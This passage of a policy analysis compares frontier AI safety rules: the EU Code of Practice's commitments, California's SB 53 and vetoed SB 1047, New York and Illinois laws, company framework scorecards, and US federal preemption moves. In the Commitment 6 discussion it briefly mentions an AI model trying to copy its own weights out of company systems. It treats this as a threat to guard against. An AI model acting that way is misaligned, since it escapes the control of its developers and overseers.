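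OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 did not track manipulation, but the governance framework OpenAI later wrote with the Code and SB 53 in mind does. This is a fairly clear case of the Code changing what a company writes down, though it does not show that OpenAI's models became less manipulative. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The drafters' examples include the concentration of power and risks to democratic processes, privacy and the environment.

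**Commitment 3** is to analyse each risk. The Code keeps the testing for dangerous abilities that is central to company frameworks. It also requires signatories to model how a harm could come about and estimate its likelihood and severity, either as a number or in words such as "moderate". Tests must meet scientific standards. For example, they must be reproducible, and testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

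After release, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This partly removes the obstacle that Bommasani and colleagues found in companies' terms of service.

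Outside evaluators also have a role before release. They must test the model in addition to the company's own staff, and they may not depend on the company financially or be under its control. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

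The first exception is narrower than it sounds. B must know the reference model thoroughly, including its weights, so it could not simply claim that its model is weaker than A's. In practice it would have to compare the new model with one of its own or with one whose weights and other relevant details were available to it. The second exception is more worrying. Few organisations can test a frontier model for its usefulness to weapon-makers, and a company that searches for an evaluator without success can still release its model, so outside testing is not a strict condition of release. It is hard to see a better rule while qualified evaluators are scarce.

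**Commitment 4** is to decide whether the risks are acceptable and to go ahead only if they are. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had promised much the same. Under the Code, companies must set measurable risk tiers in advance and add a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. If a risk becomes unacceptable after release, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

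**Commitment 5**, on safety measures, contains the least new material. Signatories must choose measures that can withstand attempts to get around them. The examples are familiar from system cards: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do, and giving vetted users access first.

**Commitment 6** requires signatories to protect their models from theft. Company frameworks commonly address this, but the Code is much more specific. A signatory's defences must be designed to stop, among others, a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The signatory must also guard against insiders, a term that includes an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. An appendix lists measures such as encryption, background checks and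 a register of every device that stores the weights. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same ends, and a model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt.

**Commitment 7** is to send the AI Office a Model Report, a fuller and mostly confidential relative of the system card.

**Commitment 8** is about who inside the company is responsible. Company frameworks had some of this, as OpenAI's advisory group and board committee show. Samwald and colleagues distinguish four responsibilities and describe an arrangement that a company can adopt if it wants to be presumed to have allocated them properly. At A it might look like this:

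- The board's risk committee oversees the whole system.
- The heads of research and product own the risks that their work creates, and delegate parts of them to managers below.
- A chief risk officer supports and monitors them, and may not also be in charge of research or products.
- The head of internal audit checks that the system works and reports to the board.

Separating the second and third roles is probably the most important addition, because a head of product who also had to certify the product's safety would have a reason to be lenient. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by letting staff challenge decisions and by not punishing whistleblowers.

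The code takes 40 pages to explain four lines of law, but Measure 8.1, which defines the roles, still leaves companies unsure what to do, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose, notes how it reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a checklist.

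**Commitment 9** is to track and report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

**Commitment 10** is to keep records and, in some cases, to inform the public. The Code requires less publication than Californian law. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET 2025) criticises this because it greatly reduces public scrutiny. The criticism matters less for a company like A, which has to publish its framework in California anyway. California does not cover B, so the public might never see more than a summary of B's framework.

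### How much companies were already doing

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues tested the claim that the Code builds on industry practice. For each safety measure, they looked for relevant passages in public documents, mainly safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

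This suggests that most of the Code had some precedent in industry, but the evidence is limited. Five companies are fewer than half of those examined, and Stelling and colleagues do not claim even that much support for the remaining measures. A relevant passage may also promise less than the measure requires. A statement that a company "may work with external experts", for example, is relevant to outside evaluation but does not commit the company to it. The researchers examined what companies had written and explicitly did not judge whether any of them would comply with the law.

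The report was also based on the third draft, which had 16 safety commitments, while the final text has ten. It came out on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code. The broad conclusion probably still holds, but citing it as a finding about a particular measure in the final text requires checking that the measure was kept.

CSET concluded that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". The two findings appear opposed but are compatible, because Stelling and colleagues asked whether several companies had said something relevant to a measure, while CSET compared the whole chapter with what companies typically do. Each practice can exist at five companies even if no company follows them all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that a company combining the best practice of each of its peers would have scored about three times the median. Every signatory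 to the Code commits to something closer to that combination, so a typical company faces a considerable burden even where each measure has a precedent.

METR's example framework illustrates this combination with a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies. The November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53 and includes a key showing which passages come from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. One document can apparently satisfy much of what the EU and Californian laws require.

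The template also shows how much the Code leaves to the company. An August 2025 version contains a sample risk tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that keeps out most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would need identity checks on users who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the Code prescribes neither the tier nor the safeguards, and warns that the safeguards might not be sufficient. In the later version, METR adds that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

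### What a company gains by signing

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code, so the reason to sign has to be some legal or practical advantage. Commentators disagree about what that advantage is. CSET writes that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act.

Article 55 does not support this. Under its second paragraph, companies "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, is published. The paragraph gives the presumption of conformity to companies that comply with such a standard, as far as the standard covers the duty in question, but not to companies that follow a code. Samwald and colleagues also acknowledge in their first objective that adherence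 is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Standards are not expected before August 2027, so no company has the presumption yet.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for signatories to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, which it expects to mean less paperwork and more predictability for them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must show that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then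 assesses.

Suppose A signs the Code and follows it fully, but A's testing turns out to have a serious flaw. The Commission could still find that A had broken the Act, though A's adherence to the Code would be strong evidence in its favour. If A had a true presumption of conformity, the Commission would have to start by assuming that A had complied. The difference would matter in court, though perhaps rarely in everyday supervision.

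### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission now lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the shorter list does not by itself prove that any have.

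Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said it supported AI safety, but it objected to other parts of the Code, particularly the copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi reported that the American government also objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. These companies still have to comply with the Act if they put a model with systemic risk on the European market.

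### The case for the design

The main attraction of the European design is that a company cannot lower its duties by rewriting its own framework. Under SB 53, A could drop its biological weapons test in this way. In Europe, A could replace the test with a better one, but it could not stop assessing biological risk. If A has signed the Code, it must assess that risk for every model with systemic risk and use state-of-the-art tests where the Code calls for a full evaluation. If it has not signed, it must still evaluate the model under Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate.

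The design also separates lasting legal duties from details that need updating. Legislators settled the duties in 2024, and the details are in the Code, which the AI Office reviews at least every two years. Testing methods age quickly, and the Code can in principle keep up with them. However, each signatory has to sign the new version, so a company that dislikes a stricter text can decline to sign and argue that its own methods are good enough.

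The cost of training large models may also work in Europe's favour. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions just to avoid the Act, because models above 10^25 FLOP are so expensive. If CSET is right, the safety work a company does for Europe will also benefit its users elsewhere. This applies to testing and to safeguards built into the model, but less to safeguards that a company can switch on by country.

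### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta's objection has some basis in the text. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, chief risk officers, forecasts of future capabilities or a healthy risk culture, but signatories to the Code must address all of them. If companies must in practice follow the Code, unelected experts have added obligations that the legislature did not write.

The breadth of the Act's second duty is part of the answer. A company cannot "assess and mitigate" risks without making someone responsible for it, and any useful guidance will contain details that the statute lacks. The drafters cite recital 114 as part of their legal basis for most of the commitments, including the one on responsibilities. That recital mentions independent external testing, "as appropriate", and gives accountability and governance processes as examples of good risk management. A recital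 helps interpret a law but creates no duties, so its support for the Code is not conclusive. The coverage of manipulation is easier to defend because the Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The Commission also answers that no company has to sign the Code. A company that considers outside evaluation excessive can decline and show that its internal tests are adequate. Companies have this choice in law, but it is limited in practice. CSET calls the Code a "useful signal" of the depth and rigour that the Commission might expect from companies that choose another route, and an official who has to judge Meta's alternative will naturally compare it with what Google and OpenAI have agreed to do. The objection is therefore weak as a claim that the Code unlawfully binds companies, but stronger as a warning that a voluntary text can become the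 measure of compliance without going through a legislature.

Other critics think the Code demands too little. CSET points out that companies set their own level of acceptable risk, and that commercial interests can easily make them less cautious. Setting the level in advance makes it harder to change at the last minute, and the company has to justify it to the AI Office. But the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. If A has set its limits too generously, it can put the model on the market with a well-written justification, and the Commission has to catch the mistake afterwards.

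## The case for binding standards and outside audits

California and the European Union both let a company decide how much risk from its own model is acceptable. Advocates of binding standards think a company under commercial pressure should not make that decision alone. They want the law to set minimum safeguards and outsiders to check that companies have put them in place.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the lead drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter, argued in 2024 that companies should not grade their own homework, and that nobody would accept such a system for medicines, aircraft or food. He was supporting SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom later vetoed. The comparison is fair about incentives, since AI companies also profit from releasing a product early, but it is weaker about testing methods. Medicines regulators can demand clinical trials, which scientists have refined over decades,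 and no test of a frontier model is as well established.

### The argument against SB 53 as a federal standard

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes SB 53 as a first step but thinks Congress should not adopt it for the whole country. One of its main complaints is that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments. The state has to learn of violations from the press, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions, so the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

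The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must promise, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they are important. The group adds that a company has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. However, a company whose framework promises to withdraw such a model must keep that promise, at least until it rewrites the framework.

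Some of the group's objections apply mainly to a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update SB 53 when it becomes outdated, but Congress may take years to pass even a widely supported change. The group therefore wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which models and developers the law covers and what they must report. It also wants federal experts to have legal powers to respond quickly if a catastrophe is under way or imminent. SB 53 provides no such powers, whereas the European Commission can have a company withdraw a model.

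The group wants agencies to set standards through a formal process that could draw on the best practices in the companies' frameworks, and then to hold every company to those standards. Whether this would produce good standards depends on what the frameworks contain.

### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion was whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we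 may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will".

The researchers grouped the criteria into four areas of equal weight. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for an average of 34%, the highest overall. OpenAI followed with 33%, then G42 of the United Arab Emirates with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

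| Area | What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Median | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and work out how they could lead to harm | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Limits on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
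| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that took the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve.

No company committed in its framework to a process for finding dangers outside the categories it already tracked. No company said what probability of catastrophe it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI, for instance, defines how much damage counts as severe harm but does not say whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of it. Companies also set no measurable targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The median score for measures against loss of control was only 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

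Oversight was also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier version described one dangerous capability level as the ability to speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024, but the new version gave no figure. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. By contrast, they note, Anthropic published extensive reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

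The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they note that other industries had decades to develop such practices. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The comparison between companies is more informative, because every practice behind the combined scores already appears in at least one company's framework.

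### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute looks beyond the frameworks in its AI Safety Index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. The Index has 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblowing, and harm that models have already caused. The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. The expert panel then graded the companies on the American scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0):

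| Company | Overall grade | Points | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", its preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute reports that even the American companies' fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear rule about who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting alternative.

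Both assessments rate even the best frameworks as mediocre, but they are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading. One of the seven panellists is the president of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. These connections make the agreement weaker evidence, though they don't make the grades wrong.

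### What a grade can show about conduct

Grading a company's safety framework shows what the company has promised, but it may do more or less than that. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Another company might take great care and write little about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that its method checked whether a process was present and could not judge the quality of that process. A company could earn marks for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass.

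The Index includes some evidence of conduct, such as safety incidents and benchmark results. But the Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose their protections. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

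Mistral, for example, came last in the Index, and the institute's first recommendation was that the company publish a framework. But Mistral has signed the EU's Code, and if it has sent the AI Office a framework under it, the panel could not have read the full text.

Under SB 53, a vague sentence in a company's framework becomes a vague legal duty, whatever the company does in private. The low scores suggest that a court would have found little to enforce in most of the frameworks as they stood when SaferAI graded them, though they do not prove that companies behave badly.

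### Laws that would have limited what companies may release

SB 1047 would have set its own legal limit for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

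The shutdown duty would not have required a company that had published its model's weights to disable copies that other people had downloaded. But before publishing the weights, the company would still have had to consider whether the risk was unreasonable.

The bill reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For these, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. Suppose developer A, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, spent $300 million on computing power to train its model. The maximum penalty would have been $30 million for the first violation and $90 million for the next, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

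In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. The first objection also applies to SB 53, which he later signed, because that law uses a compute threshold.

New York's legislature passed a similar limit in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised that version of the act because it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amendments of March 2026 removed that ban.

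Suppose A's tests show that its model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and that one malicious user in fifty can get around the safeguards. Under SB 53, A may release the model if its framework allows this and A reports the results honestly. Under New York's dropped ban, the Attorney General could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable, even if A's framework allowed the release. This would have provided a remedy against reckless companies. But the bill set no figure, so even a careful company could not have known in advance whether one in fifty was too many.

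### Who audits, against what standard and who pays

No such ban is in force in California, New York or Illinois, but Illinois has adopted a yearly audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states do not require one. Much of the Illinois law, SB 315, repeats SB 53, including the ten topics and the instruction to describe how the company "approaches" them.

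The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be demonstrably competent, including having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify if it had worked with such specialists.

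The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Act contains no standard for how safe a model has to be. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor does not test the model or decide whether its safeguards are adequate. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power.

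The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act does not entitle these authorities to the unredacted report. The company makes the redactions, which must have a legitimate reason such as cybersecurity or trade secrets, so officials may be unable to see the details behind an unfavourable finding.

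If A had skipped its promised test for biological weapons, an auditor could have discovered this by comparing the framework with A's records, and the state would not have had to wait for a whistleblower. A company that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Illinois will let companies follow a federal rule instead of the Act only if that rule requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

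California has chosen a voluntary scheme. According to CIO Dive, Newsom has signed SB 813, which establishes how outside organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" under the state's Government Operations Agency, with expertise requirements for the "independent verification organizations". The law takes effect in January 2027. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* instead describes SB 813 as creating a commission that will write voluntary safety standards.

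SB 813, which McNerney presents as carrying out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group, does so only in part, because the companies that most need checking have the least reason to volunteer. Its registry of auditors may be more useful. Illinois requires competent auditors but provides no list of them, so companies there could look for candidates in California's registry.

### Are there enough auditors?

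Critics doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. Few organisations understand frontier models well, and some of those already work with the companies they would have to audit. The Future of Life Institute therefore revised its latest questionnaire to ask companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. Strict independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors.

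The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the objection weak because the audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to prepare, and because the new demand should encourage people to develop auditing skills and methods. This is a reasonable answer for Illinois, where the auditor's main task is to compare what a company did with what it had promised. It would be less convincing for a law that required auditors to judge whether safeguards could stop a skilled attacker. That work needs specialists whose scarcity led the drafters of the EU's Code to allow an exception from outside testing.

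Letting the company choose its auditor could also weaken the auditor's independence. If A dislikes a critical report, it can hire another firm the next year, so auditors have a reason to be lenient even when their fee does not depend on the result. Publication offers some protection, since the lead auditor must sign the report and would risk public embarrassment if A later had a serious failure. Having the state assign auditors and bill the companies would offer stronger protection. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it has a way to collect the money.

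### Could penalties drive evaluators away?

If the state could fine an evaluator for missing a danger, a small non-profit might refuse the work, leaving it to large firms with good insurance. SB 1047 allowed penalties against auditors only for knowingly making a material misrepresentation. In Illinois, the civil penalties for audit failures apply only to the developer. Neither text would punish an auditor for an honest mistake, although a client might still sue over careless work.

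Penalties on developers could do harm indirectly, because a company that risks a fine for each broken promise may keep its records brief and show the auditor as little as possible. The duty to give the auditor all necessary material limits this, since a company that withheld some of it would arguably not have had the audit the law requires. Fines also tempt companies to promise less in their frameworks, which is harder to prevent.

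### Audits of weak rules

An auditor who checks a company against its own framework may give it a clean report even if the framework is bad. If the company promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the auditor can confirm that it considered them. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, provided for outside reviews about once a year, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that these covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

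Supporters of the Illinois law largely accept this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that companies need to publish concrete frameworks for the audit to fulfil its purpose, though the Act does little to make them do so. The Center also supports starting with a modest audit because experts still dispute how to measure safety, so an auditor would have no agreed standard for anything more ambitious.

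Advocates of binding standards can answer that legislators need not wait for agreement on everything. SaferAI's scores point to governance as a possible place to start. A company that combined the best governance provisions of all twelve would score 75%, and the researchers suggest that this is because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal audits. A legislature could require these of every large developer now, much as signatories to the EU's Code are already asked to divide up responsibility for risk. An auditor could check whether the committees, officers and internal audits exist and have real authority.

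The same exercise yields only 39% for risk analysis, where the researchers think the necessary methods may not exist yet. A statute that set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, or a maximum failure rate for safeguards, would rely on measurements that nobody can yet make with confidence. The case for binding standards is therefore stronger for rules on how a company makes and checks its decisions than for limits on how dangerous a model may be.

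## The case for voluntary frameworks and a single federal rule

If nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is, legislators might also conclude that they should leave safety to the companies. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry take roughly this view. If there must be rules, they want Congress to pass one light law that preempts, or overrides, state laws.

### Why leave the frameworks voluntary?

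The main argument for voluntary frameworks is that testing methods soon go out of date, and a company with such a framework can replace a poor test the same day. Anthropic made this argument against rigid government standards. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that the ones industry had helped to shape were the lightest. In its view, the reason may be that companies want to make decisions that suit their own products and business models, not that they want to do less about safety.

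The need for flexibility is a good argument against writing specific tests into law, but a weaker one against SB 53, which lets a company replace a test if it explains the change.

Voluntary frameworks could also encourage companies to be more ambitious, because a company that faces no fine for missing a target can set a difficult one and admit when it falls short. But the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, were vague, so the lack of penalties had not led companies to make precise promises.

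The administration also worries about falling behind China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS describes winning the global AI race as the aim of the administration's policy. It is hard to tell how much the state frontier laws slow companies down, because California's has been in force for less than a year and the leading companies already did most of what it requires.

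### Do the rules favour large companies?

Opponents of state laws often argue that rules protect incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue and a start-up cannot. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a debate in December 2026, he said inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

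Schruers's example was online safety law, where some states require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they would need to do so. A small company could well struggle with such rules. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and developer B has no duties under any of them. The argument about incumbents therefore applies to much of state AI law but hardly to these three laws, which if anything put the largest companies at a slight disadvantage.

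### Why one federal law?

The case for a single rule holds even if every developer is large, because a frontier model is the same product in California and New York, and a pandemic or a large cyberattack would not stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

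State legislators also introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to a CCIA count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, so some 94% of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what Congress would gain by replacing SB 53.

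State rules for frontier developers are fairly uniform so far, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. A developer can write one framework for all three states, report incidents by New York's earlier deadline and hire an auditor for Illinois. The burden would grow if more states passed laws with different definitions, and it makes sense for Congress to act before that happens. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports a federal bill, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that it would replace a patchwork of fifty states with clear and uniform standards.

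### What the administration has done

A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The administration then tried to block state AI laws without Congress.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

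A president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued since the order appeared. The task force has to persuade a court, but states may yield before a court rules. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

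The administration also opposed a frontier bill in Utah while legislators were still considering it. Fiefia's HB 286 resembled SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A committee of Utah's lower house had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration evidently objects to light disclosure laws as well as strict ones.

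In recommendations dated 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CSIS describes the document as a lean outline with seven pillars, including preemption of existing and future state laws. The document has no legal force of its own. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

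**The June 2026 order.** The administration became more worried about frontier models in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had been proved safe. The order Trump signed in early June was weaker. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release.

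The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for abilities that matter to national security. According to CSIS, CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements let CAISI examine a model before the public can use it, but no federal statute lets CAISI block the release of a model that does badly in testing.

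On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its terms go further than those of SB 53, which does not require outside audits. But if a company signed the accord and never hired an auditor, no regulator could fine it for breaking the accord.

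### Has voluntary restraint been enough?

The voluntary system has produced some results. Five leading developers agreed to let the government test their models, though no law obliged them to. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. Most of the twelve companies with safety frameworks wrote them before any American law required one.

When frameworks are voluntary, the companies that most need restraint can decline it or change their minds. Some of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework never did, and four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. CSIS lists five companies with testing agreements, and Meta is not one of them.

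The administration did not rely only on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, soon after the voluntary order, it used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. This step is hard to reconcile with the claim that voluntary frameworks suffice, though it can be defended as a response to an exceptional danger. A company would probably also find such a sudden order harder to plan for than a statute.

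### The Great American AI Act

Congress began work on replacing the state laws in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four other members of the House. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and much of it was about research, jobs and cybersecurity. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would also establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

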